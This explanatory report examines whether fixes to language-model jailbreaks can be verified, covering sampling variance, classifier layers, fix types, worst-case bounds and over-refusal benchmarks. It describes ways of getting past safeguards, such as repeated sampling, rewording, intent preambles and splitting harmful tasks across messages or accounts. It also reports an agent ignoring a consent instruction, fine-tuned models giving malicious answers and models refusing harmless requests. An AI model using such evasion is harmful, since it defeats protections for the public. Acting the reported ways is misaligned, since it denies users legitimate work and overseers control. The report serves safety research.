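# Whether jailbreak fixes can be verified as closing safety gaps in language models

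## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the kinds of fix

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce output its safeguards exist to prevent. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and add filters and monitoring for the same purpose. None of these safeguards works every time. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer normally changes the model or its safeguards (a fix) and says that the problem is solved. This may mean only that the reported prompt no longer works, or it may mean that the developer has closed a safety gap, which is a set of inputs on which the system produced forbidden output more often than some agreed limit. The second claim is much harder to check.

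Governments have started to act on such claims. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. This came after researchers at Amazon and other companies reported a jailbreak that Anthropic did not immediately fix. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone and restored it on July 1 with a new filter.

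### One prompt, many answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because of this process, called sampling, the same prompt can produce many different answers, some likely and some rare.

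Suppose a model refuses a forbidden request 98% of the time. A tester who sends it once will very probably see a refusal and may record the prompt as safe, but an attacker who sends the same prompt 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰, if the responses are independent).

Real models do waver like this, at least small ones. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to four openly available models. Each request was sent 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures (the temperature controls how random the sampling is). Another model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. These figures overstate the danger, since some changes were between refusals and partial answers,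 and requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group. But the instability still makes single trials less reliable as tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, a single trial agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling only 92.5% of the time.

Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label at temperature zero, a setting that should prevent this because the software always takes the most probable token. Some of the changes were noise in the labeling (at least 9 of the 81 for one model), but some probably came from the computers running the models.

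Horace He explained why the same prompt can produce different outputs in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at different times, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the more likely one can change.

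He asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines rewritten to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test job with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same diagnosis for SGLang, another widely used program for running models.

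With deterministic software of this kind, two testers could reproduce each other's results exactly. They would still learn little about similar prompts, because changing one word of a request creates a new input that may get a different answer.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few. CNAS cites the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days as a universal jailbreak. Users could attach it to almost any question, including ones about weapons, hacking or prohibited sexual content, and the model would answer.

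There is no settled threshold for "wide", though. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) requires a technique to succeed across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of target questions in one domain. Its tests used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a majority would be five. But its main result is that no attack got answers to all eight in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. An attack that worked on six of the eight would meet the paper's definition of universal without contradicting that result. To interpret a claim of "no universal jailbreak", readers need to know how many questions were tested and how many an attack had to succeed on.

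Developers care about a jailbreak's breadth because serious misuse usually takes many steps. OpenAI argues that a real cyberattack needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that having to find a new jailbreak for each one would take an attacker far more effort. This seems right, but a narrow jailbreak could still supply the one step that an otherwise competent attacker lacks. OpenAI allows for this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model much better at hacking. The company gives priority to reusable attacks but also tracks task-specific failures that enable a consequential step. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes a jailbreak as "minor" if it reaches only requests the safeguards were blocking out of caution, or at most some ambiguous ones.

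### The layers of a 2026 deployment

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline. It makes the model less likely to produce forbidden answers and more likely to refuse.

Safety classifiers are separate models that score the main model's inputs or outputs for harm and block those that score too high. Running a good classifier on every message takes a lot of compute, so developers now arrange classifiers in stages. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe that needs very little compute checks all traffic by looking at the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Anything suspicious goes to a stronger classifier that, as Anthropic explains, examines both sides of the conversation. Because the probe doesn't refuse anyone itself, it can tolerate more false alarms. The whole system flagged 0.05%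 of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. OpenAI's version for the larger GPT-5.6 models can pause a reply while the user is reading it, check whether the content is harmful, and then resume the reply or cut it off.

Another model may answer a blocked request, so the user doesn't always see a refusal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

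Other layers work more slowly, or before the conversation starts. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors and may restrict or ban them. Both companies also reserve the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

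An attacker who wants a forbidden answer has to get past every layer that acts in real time, but multiple layers help the defender only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Layering also means that a jailbreak of the model is a different finding from a jailbreak of the deployed system. For example, OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak tests on the model without the production classifiers.

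### Attack success, false positives and misses

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, under stated rules, that yield forbidden output, and it depends heavily on those rules. OpenAI measured how many tasks in a hacking benchmark an attacker could complete using the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the figure was 83.0%, almost the same as for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the full safeguards on, it was 10.0%, and after further mitigations it was 0%, though that result covers only this attack. Published rates also differ in how they count retries. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI allows the attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them, which is much stricter than averaging over single attempts.

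A miss is a harmful request or output that the safeguards let through. On a deliberately hard test set, OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 missed 5.2% of the biology cases and 19.4% of the cybersecurity cases. The rates on ordinary traffic are probably quite different, because the test set leaned toward borderline material.

A false positive is a harmless request that the safeguards block or refuse. Developers often publish the share of all traffic that a classifier flags, which includes some harmful requests and so gives only an upper limit on false positives. If a system flags 0.05% of requests, at most 0.05% of requests are false positives.

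### What a developer can change

The simplest fix is to block a phrase. The developer adds a rule that rejects any input containing a particular string, perhaps a distinctive line from the reported jailbreak. The rule is deterministic, so it blocks that string every time. It does not change the model, which would still answer the original prompt if it received it, and a paraphrase that omits the string gets past the rule.

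Retraining a safety classifier has a wider effect. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, with comments from experts. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still triggered on dangerous material. The aim was to loosen the classifier, and biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The same kind of retraining can tighten a classifier against a reported jailbreak, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in June, which also made it block more harmless coding requests. Either way, the new classifier may score any input differently from the old one, including inputs nobody tested, and may allow some that the old one blocked. The main model doesn't change, so its distribution of answers to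 any input that gets past the classifier is the same as before.

A developer can also leave the classifier alone and move its threshold. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and the system blocks everything above 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 also blocks everything between 0.6 and 0.8. Unlike retraining, this cannot let through anything that was previously blocked. But it doesn't stop a jailbreak that scores 0.1, because its score has not changed. Lowering the threshold further catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and developers choose where to stop. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their main classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. They based that limit on how many refusals ordinary users would face, and measured robustness afterward. Anthropic calls the probably harmless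 requests that it blocks on purpose a "safety margin". For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic kept that margin wide, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

Further refusal training changes the model itself. The developer adds examples of attacks paired with safe responses and adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine all of its probabilities. Because the same weights produce every answer, the probabilities of responses to any prompt may shift, including harmless ones. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers and drew half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training. On the most severe biology requests, Astra's safety score was 0.998, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1% for Sol. The two models differ in many other ways, so these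 figures cannot isolate the effect of the refusal training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check whether any worked again. Classifiers that read only text can be kept unchanged after such training. Probes that read activations may need changes, because activation patterns differ from model to model and OpenAI tunes its probes separately for each.

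A learned prefix is a fix between a filter and retraining. It is text, or numbers standing in for text, that the developer places before every conversation. An optimization procedure selects the prefix to make the model more likely to refuse harmful prompts. The weights do not change, and the developer can remove the prefix at any time. But because the prefix changes the model's input in every conversation, it can also change the answers to harmless prompts. Developers can only find out by experiment how far the added caution extends beyond the examples used to find the prefix.

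Finally, the developer can tighten access or monitoring. CNAS lists requiring verified identity and ending public access among the possible responses to a serious jailbreak. Milder measures apply to individual accounts. For users it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI switches GPT-6 Astra to a stricter refusal boundary that it built in during training. Identity checks and bans alone don't change the model's distribution of answers, only who can sample from it and how often. For the prompt that the model refuses 98 times in 100, shutting the attacker's account after 10 attempts instead of 50 reduces the chance of at least one forbidden answer from about 64% to about 18%, unless the attacker opens another account.

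## What it would mean for a safety gap to be closed

A developer who announces that it has fixed a jailbreak could mean any of five things. From weakest to strongest, each including the ones before it, they are:

1. The reported prompt no longer works.
2. The technique behind the prompt no longer works, for this request or for others.
3. No input that an attacker can find within a stated budget gets the forbidden output.
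4. The fix has opened no new safety gap, and harmless requests still get useful answers.
5. All of this stays true after later updates.

Even the weakest claim needs a number. Because models sample their answers, the developer has to state how often the prompt may still work.

When a fix targets a technique, it is hard to decide what counts as the same technique. Anthropic reported that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but this figure depends on which prompts Anthropic counted as cases. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports a similar result for a learned prefix. Known attack methods succeeded on all 100 sampled requests without the prefix and on none with it. This result is good evidence about the methods tested but weak evidence about untested ones.

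An attacker's budget can include queries, hours, money, skill and access, such as whether the attacker has the model's weights or only a chat window. A claim that a safety gap is closed needs a limit of this kind, because a model gives a small probability to almost any text, including forbidden text, so an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually get it.

A fix can also harm ordinary use, which has to be measured separately. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) contains 400 cases in which one of eight open models gave a harmful answer. Each prompt comes with 19 generated harmful rewordings, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless prompts with a similar structure or vocabulary. The paper tests four repair methods that adjust a model's activations as it runs. One method raised the refusal rate of Google's small Gemma 3 4B on harmful prompts from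 18.2% to 87.1%, but reduced the share of similar harmless prompts it answered from 98.8% to 28.4%. A general test of ability may not reveal this kind of damage. With another method, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.07 points on a standard knowledge exam, while its score on the harmless prompts fell by 26.3 points. The harmful rewordings all make the same request as the original prompt, so even if a model refused every one, that would not show that a jailbreak technique fails on other requests.

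### Average-case and worst-case closure

The claim about an attacker's budget has two precise versions. Let P(forbidden output | x) be the probability that the whole system, classifiers included, produces forbidden output when it receives the input x. Let ε be the agreed limit. The gap is closed on average, for a distribution of inputs D, if

E[P(forbidden output | x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D,

where E stands for the average. It is closed in the worst case, for a set of inputs S, if

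max P(forbidden output | x) ≤ ε, over all x in S.

An average can't exceed a maximum, so a system that meets the worst-case condition also meets the average-case condition for any distribution over the same inputs. But a system can meet the average-case condition and fail the worst-case one. Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 and D consists of a million equally likely prompts. Ten of them produce forbidden output 90% of the time, and each of the others does so one time in a million. The average is about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, while the maximum is 0.9, or 9,000 times the limit. A tester who draws 10,000 prompts at random has about a 90% chance of missing all ten bad ones, but an attacker who learns of one will usually get forbidden output on the first try.

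Real models can vary this much between wordings of one question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rephrase each harmful question in 25 ways, without trying to get around any safeguards. Microsoft's open model Phi-4 had an estimated 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ probability of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one rewording, the estimate was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. A developer who tested only the original wording, even 100,000 times, would probably have seen no harmful answer.

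The average-case version suits ordinary users, who aren't looking for failures. But a large service has so many users that someone will enter a bad prompt by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore also consider the chance that at least one of n randomly drawn inputs exceeds a limit. If a fraction q of inputs exceeds it, this chance is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. In the example above, q is 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 ordinary queries have a 63% chance of including at least one of the ten bad prompts. A service with billions of queries a day receives that many in seconds.

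The worst-case version is better for modeling attackers because they choose their inputs. If every input in S has at most an ε chance of producing forbidden output, an attacker who makes k attempts has at most a kε chance of getting it, whichever inputs in S they pick. Keeping that chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000, and rates that small are difficult to estimate.

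It is hard to choose S, the set of inputs on which a system must behave safely. If S contains every possible text, it includes inputs that no attacker would ever find, and almost no system will pass. A system tested only on what red-teamers have already tried can pass and then fail against the next attacker. Limiting S to what can be found within a fixed budget, such as 100 hours of searching, doesn't solve the problem, because the results depend on who is searching.

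### Testing, verification and certification

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and examining the outputs. Verification means showing, to a stated standard of evidence, that a precise claim about the system is true. Certification means producing a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that covers every input in a defined set, including untested ones.

A test can refute a claim of closure much more easily than it can support one. In *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) fix a model, a prompt, a sampling method and a judge of what counts as forbidden, then search for a forbidden response whose probability is above a threshold. Finding one proves the vulnerability, but they treat a negative answer as provisional because the search covers only part of an enormous space of responses. Their threshold also applies to each response separately, whereas P(forbidden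 output | x) is the total probability of all forbidden responses. A thousand forbidden responses with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each could therefore all fall below the threshold while adding up to 10%.

A tester can verify average-case closure, with a small, stated chance of error, by drawing inputs at random from D and computing a confidence bound on the average rate. Random draws can't give such a bound on the maximum over a large set, because they may miss the worst input. Bounding the maximum would take a certificate or some other argument that covers the untested inputs.

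People use the word "certification" loosely. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses "statistical certification" for bounds on the probability that a given prompt produces harmful output. Those bounds are rigorous, up to a stated chance of error, but they cover only that one prompt. Regulators often use "certification" for an official approval, which may be based only on tests.

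In conventional software, engineers can sometimes prove that a component behaves as intended. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proving critical parts, such as access control, correct instead of patching flaws one at a time. Galois works in this field, so it has an interest in the argument. Such a proof needs an exact specification, and nobody has written one for "forbidden output". Developers instead rely on a judge, usually a written policy that people or another model apply. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models away from unsafe text, explains that a worst-case guarantee would need a classifier that identifies safe text perfectly for all prompts and responses. Without one, even a valid proof would show only that the judge approves of the outputs.

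### Filters, blanket refusals and divided tasks

A filter that blocks one exact string meets the first of the five claims but not the second. David C warns against such filters in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. The post is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, but the objection applies equally to jailbreaks. The filter can still look excellent when results are averaged over real traffic. If 95% of successful attacks are copies of one published prompt, blocking that prompt stops 95% of them immediately, and the benefit lasts as long as attackers keep copying it.

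A model that refuses everything satisfies both formulas with ε equal to zero, for any D and any S. Closure therefore also requires a limit on false positives, and the developer has to choose which harmless requests to measure. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 12.2% of 2,390 requests from a sanctioned cyberdefense competition. They refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. These refusals would barely change an average over all chatbot users, since few of them are defending a network.

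Both formulas fail in a different way when an attacker divides a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool in attempts to infiltrate about 30 organizations. The attackers had broken the work into "small, seemingly innocent tasks". If the judge evaluates each message separately, every message may pass and the attackers can still carry out the operation.

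The definition can still apply here if x is the whole series of requests and the judge considers all the answers together. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that assessing single prompts is necessary but not sufficient, and that developers also need controls that work across prompts. But treating a series as one input makes the set of inputs vastly larger. With a million possible messages, there are 10⁶⁰ possible series of ten. An attacker can also spread the parts over several accounts, or over several companies' models, in which case no single developer sees the whole series.

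### Requests that serve both attack and defense

The formulas assume that someone can tell from an output alone whether it is forbidden. In cybersecurity, this often depends on who is asking. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that an incident responder and an attacker can submit the same attack code. A filter that checks only the code can't tell them apart. Asking users for their purpose doesn't solve this, because attackers can lie. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request and then complied when the same instructions came with a different preamble.

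If "forbidden" depends on the sender, P(forbidden output | x) has no fixed value for a given text x. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who send the same request are defenders and 5 are attackers. A system that always answers helps an attacker 5% of the time, while one that always refuses wrongly refuses a defender 95% of the time. A better text classifier can't improve this trade-off, because all 100 people sent the same text.

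One option is to define forbidden output by its content alone. Linder and colleagues rate a request on how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how harmful the attack would be, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. They rate scanning a private codebase for common vulnerabilities as a minimal contribution to an attack, writing exploits for those vulnerabilities as a meaningful contribution, and also finding targets and running the exploits against them as close to full automation. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a similar approach to training, in which the model is rewarded for safe and helpful output instead of having to guess the user's intent. The model can then give partial help without providing usable instructions.

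Judging content still requires the developer to decide what to prohibit, and developers and researchers disagree about this. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous, although Linder and colleagues rate such a request near the bottom of their scale. Whether an input is a jailbreak can therefore depend on whose policy applies, as in the June 2026 dispute over a technique that Fortune (2026) summed up as "Fix this code". A developer could also nominally close a gap by reclassifying the output as permitted, without changing the system, so a claim that a gap is closed has to name the policy it relies on.

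Models also apply these lines unevenly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched versions of the same task with benign, ambiguous and malicious intent. Some models looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently across the matched versions, or changed their behavior after minor rewording.

### The comparison with software patches

The word "patch" comes from software. To repair a bug well, an engineer reproduces it with an input that triggers it, then finds and fixes the cause in the code. The engineer also adds a regression test, which reruns that input after every later change to check that the bug has not returned.

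Even with this routine, patches often leave a related flaw behind. Stone (2022), of Google's security research team Project Zero, examined the 18 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists) that came to light in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) puts the count for the whole year at 17 of 41. These figures cover only exploited flaws that someone detected, so they don't give the failure rate of patches in general, but they do show that attackers find it worthwhile to return to a patched flaw.

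Some vendors blocked the reported attack's path without fixing the underlying cause, which is similar to blocking a reported jailbreak prompt. In one iOS case, the patch checked that a size was below a maximum but not that it was above a minimum.

Later changes to the code can also undo a complete fix. A second post by Stone (2022) describes a flaw in Safari that developers fixed in 2013 by blocking every path to it, and for which they added a test. In December 2016 another developer reorganized the code and unknowingly removed part of the protection. The flaw remained until January 2022, when Apple fixed it again after attackers had exploited it. When Stone ran the 2013 test on the vulnerable version, nothing crashed, because the test reached the old bug by a different path.

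Each step of the routine is harder with language models, starting with finding the cause. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can remove the cause of SQL injection by using queries that keep data and commands separate. A language model has no such separation, since it processes everything as a sequence of tokens. Most jailbreaks likewise have no faulty line of code to find. A backdoor, a secret trigger planted during training, is an exception because the trigger is a specific thing to look for. Even then, *Patcher* (2026) warns that correcting the reported prompt can leave the trigger working elsewhere.

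A written correction may also have no effect, because a model does not execute instructions the way a computer executes code. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tested patches to "skills", packages of written instructions for AI agents. The patches reduced vulnerable runs from 13 of 30 to 3. In one of those three, the patch told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's consent before running a script. The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ignored this and ran the script immediately.

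Regression tests are weaker too, since a passing test covers only one wording and a limited number of samples.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which is an advantage over makers of phone software. Stone found that some Android users waited so long for patches that attackers could keep exploiting publicly known flaws as if they were new. Developers lack this advantage when a model's weights are public, because anyone who has downloaded the old version can keep using it.

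## Why fixing one prompt changes the answers to others

A language model or safety classifier processes every input with the same weights, so a developer who adjusts them for one prompt also changes the responses to others. Most of these changes are too small to matter, but some cause the system to refuse a harmless request or allow a harmful one.

### A classifier with two weights

A classifier with only two weights can show how this happens. It represents each request as two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and has weights w = (w₁, w₂). It blocks any request whose score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is above 0.5. The weights start at (1, 0), so the second number initially has no effect.

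Someone reports a jailbreak at (0.2, 1), which scores 0.2 and passes. The developer retrains the classifier in a single step by adding half of each of the jailbreak's coordinates to the matching weight. The weights become (1.1, 0.5), and the jailbreak now scores 1.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.72, so the classifier blocks it. The same step also changes the scores of requests the developer never looked at.

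| Request | Position | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported jailbreak | (0.2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.72 | Now blocked, as intended |
| Harmless request | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.56 | Now blocked (a false positive) |
| Harmful request A | (0.6, −0.5) | 0.6 | 0.41 | Now passes (a miss) |
| Harmful request B | (1, −0.2) | 1 | 1 | Still blocked |

The fix changes each request's score by half of that request's dot product with the jailbreak. The harmless request lies in almost the same direction as the jailbreak, with a dot product of 0.92, so its score rises by 0.46. Harmful request A has a dot product of −0.38, so its score falls by 0.19. A and requests close to it now pass, which means that the fix has opened a new safety gap. Request B has a dot product of zero, so its score stays the same.

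Real classifiers use far more numbers to describe an input, so most pairs of inputs have little in common. The side effects fall mainly on inputs that the classifier represents similarly.

### From two weights to billions

In a neural network, gradients take the place of the two numbers. A prompt's gradient lists how much the model's output for that prompt would change if each weight changed slightly. When two prompts have similar gradients, a training step on one moves the output for the other in the same direction. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) derives this effect for one training step and one token. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, apply the idea to refusals. If a developer trains a model to refuse prompt x, the probability that it refuses another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to the similarity K of their gradients:

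ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

The formula covers only the first token of the answer, but that token largely determines whether the model refuses. For the two-weight classifier, K is the dot product.

Lu and colleagues trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", also rose above 20%. The two rates climbed together during training. For part of the training, even an everyday question about how hurricanes form had about a 10% chance of being refused.

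When the researchers measured K, they found that harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful had similar gradients throughout ordinary refusal training, so the training could hardly raise one refusal rate without raising the other. They then added an earlier training stage that separated the model's activations for the two groups. Afterward, refusal training produced fewer false positives and kept most of its safety benefit. A developer can therefore reduce the side effect, at least in small models. Gradient similarity can also help the developer, because training a model to refuse one version of a jailbreak can make it refuse untested versions too.

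### Refusals share internal features

The gradients are probably similar partly because models use some of the same internal features for many kinds of refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) took the difference between chat models' average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, which gave a single direction in activation space. Adding this direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless instructions, and removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful ones.

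Later work found that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals related to crime or hate speech, as well as some unrelated to harm, such as refusals of questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed considerably, and a few pairs were almost unrelated, but pushing a model along nearly any of them had the same effect.

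The test set contained 200 prompts, chosen so that each model initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. The direction for crime raised both refusal rates to at least 97% in all three models. Even the direction for incomplete questions raised the rates for Google's Gemma 2 9B to 92% on harmful prompts and 94% on harmless ones, though it barely changed Qwen 7B's rates. A model pushed this hard refuses almost everything, so the final figures can't show the effect of a weaker push. But Joad and colleagues found that the two rates also rose together as they increased the strength.

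Researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features, to study refusals. They found a small core of features that was active across different kinds of refusal, along with other features tied to one subject or style. If a fix strengthens the shared core, it will probably increase refusals well outside the reported jailbreak's subject.

Changing activations directly is different from retraining, and these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The effect also varies between model families. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found large increases in refusals for Llama and smaller ones for Gemma. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, may also differ. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four and found that refusal was harder to separate from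 general ability. A developer who changes how such a model refuses may therefore have to check that it still reasons as well as before.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also affect prompts that seem unrelated to the training examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first released in February 2025. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

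The insecure code alone can't explain the broad effect, because the same answers didn't produce it when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class. One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about the kind of author who would write them, and then imitates that author everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fits this explanation, identifying a small set of directions that carry the broad effect and were present before the training. Blocking them during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%.

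A second explanation, summarized in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is that training tends to arrive at a broad change because it fits the training examples better and more stably than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training moved the activations for its own prompts and for unrelated test prompts in overlapping directions. One would expect this overlap from shared weights, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open.

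The effect is less general than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs. It also tended to appear late in training. In 5 of the 7 runs where it occurred, they could have avoided it by stopping early, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would help, but they based this on one open model, so the larger study is probably more reliable. But both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters, so developers of the largest models have the most reason to check for the effect.

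Emergent misalignment is only partial evidence about jailbreak fixes. The experiments trained models on bad answers, whereas a fix trains them on good ones. The models trained on insecure code also mostly still refused explicitly harmful requests. The experiments show that training on one subject can change behavior on unrelated subjects, but not that a jailbreak fix will open a safety gap.

### False positives in commercial models

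False positives are a well-documented side effect of jailbreak fixes. They followed Anthropic's cybersecurity fix of June 2026 and also appear in benchmarks of harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in May 2026. The requests come in sets of three, each posing the same kind of task for different proteins. The "benign" version uses a human protein with no known risk. The "borderline" version uses one from a serious pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and the "dual-use" version uses a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The table gives the refusal rates of six of the models.

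| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

The results for Claude come closest to a before-and-after test. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 23 prompts (21 benign and 2 borderline) changed from mostly answered to mostly refused, and none changed the other way. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the stricter behavior brought no improvement in detecting harmful requests. Their data don't support that conclusion, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, leaving Opus 4.7 no room to improve, and the benchmark uses plain requests rather than jailbreaks. If Anthropic had made the system harder to jailbreak, this test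 would have shown the additional refusals but not the greater resistance to jailbreaks.

The test also can't show which part of the system changed. Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) cited safety policy in similar terms, which suggests that a filter returned a few standard messages rather than the model deciding each case. A retrained classifier could have produced the whole increase with no change to the main model.

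Models with stronger safeguards often refuse more harmless requests too. Weidener and colleagues cite OR-Bench, an earlier collection of 80,000 prompts, on which the safer of 32 models tended to show this pattern. But the trade-off varies between models. Grok 4.20 refused most dual-use requests and very few benign ones, so it separated the two better than any other model in the study, including Opus 4.7.

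These scores apply only to protein design, and a model that refuses most of these requests may refuse few everyday ones. They also predate Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In Anthropic's own tests, the retrained classifier of August 7, 2026 diverts about 85% fewer biology requests, so Fable 5 can answer many more questions about symptoms and lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Claude Opus 5.

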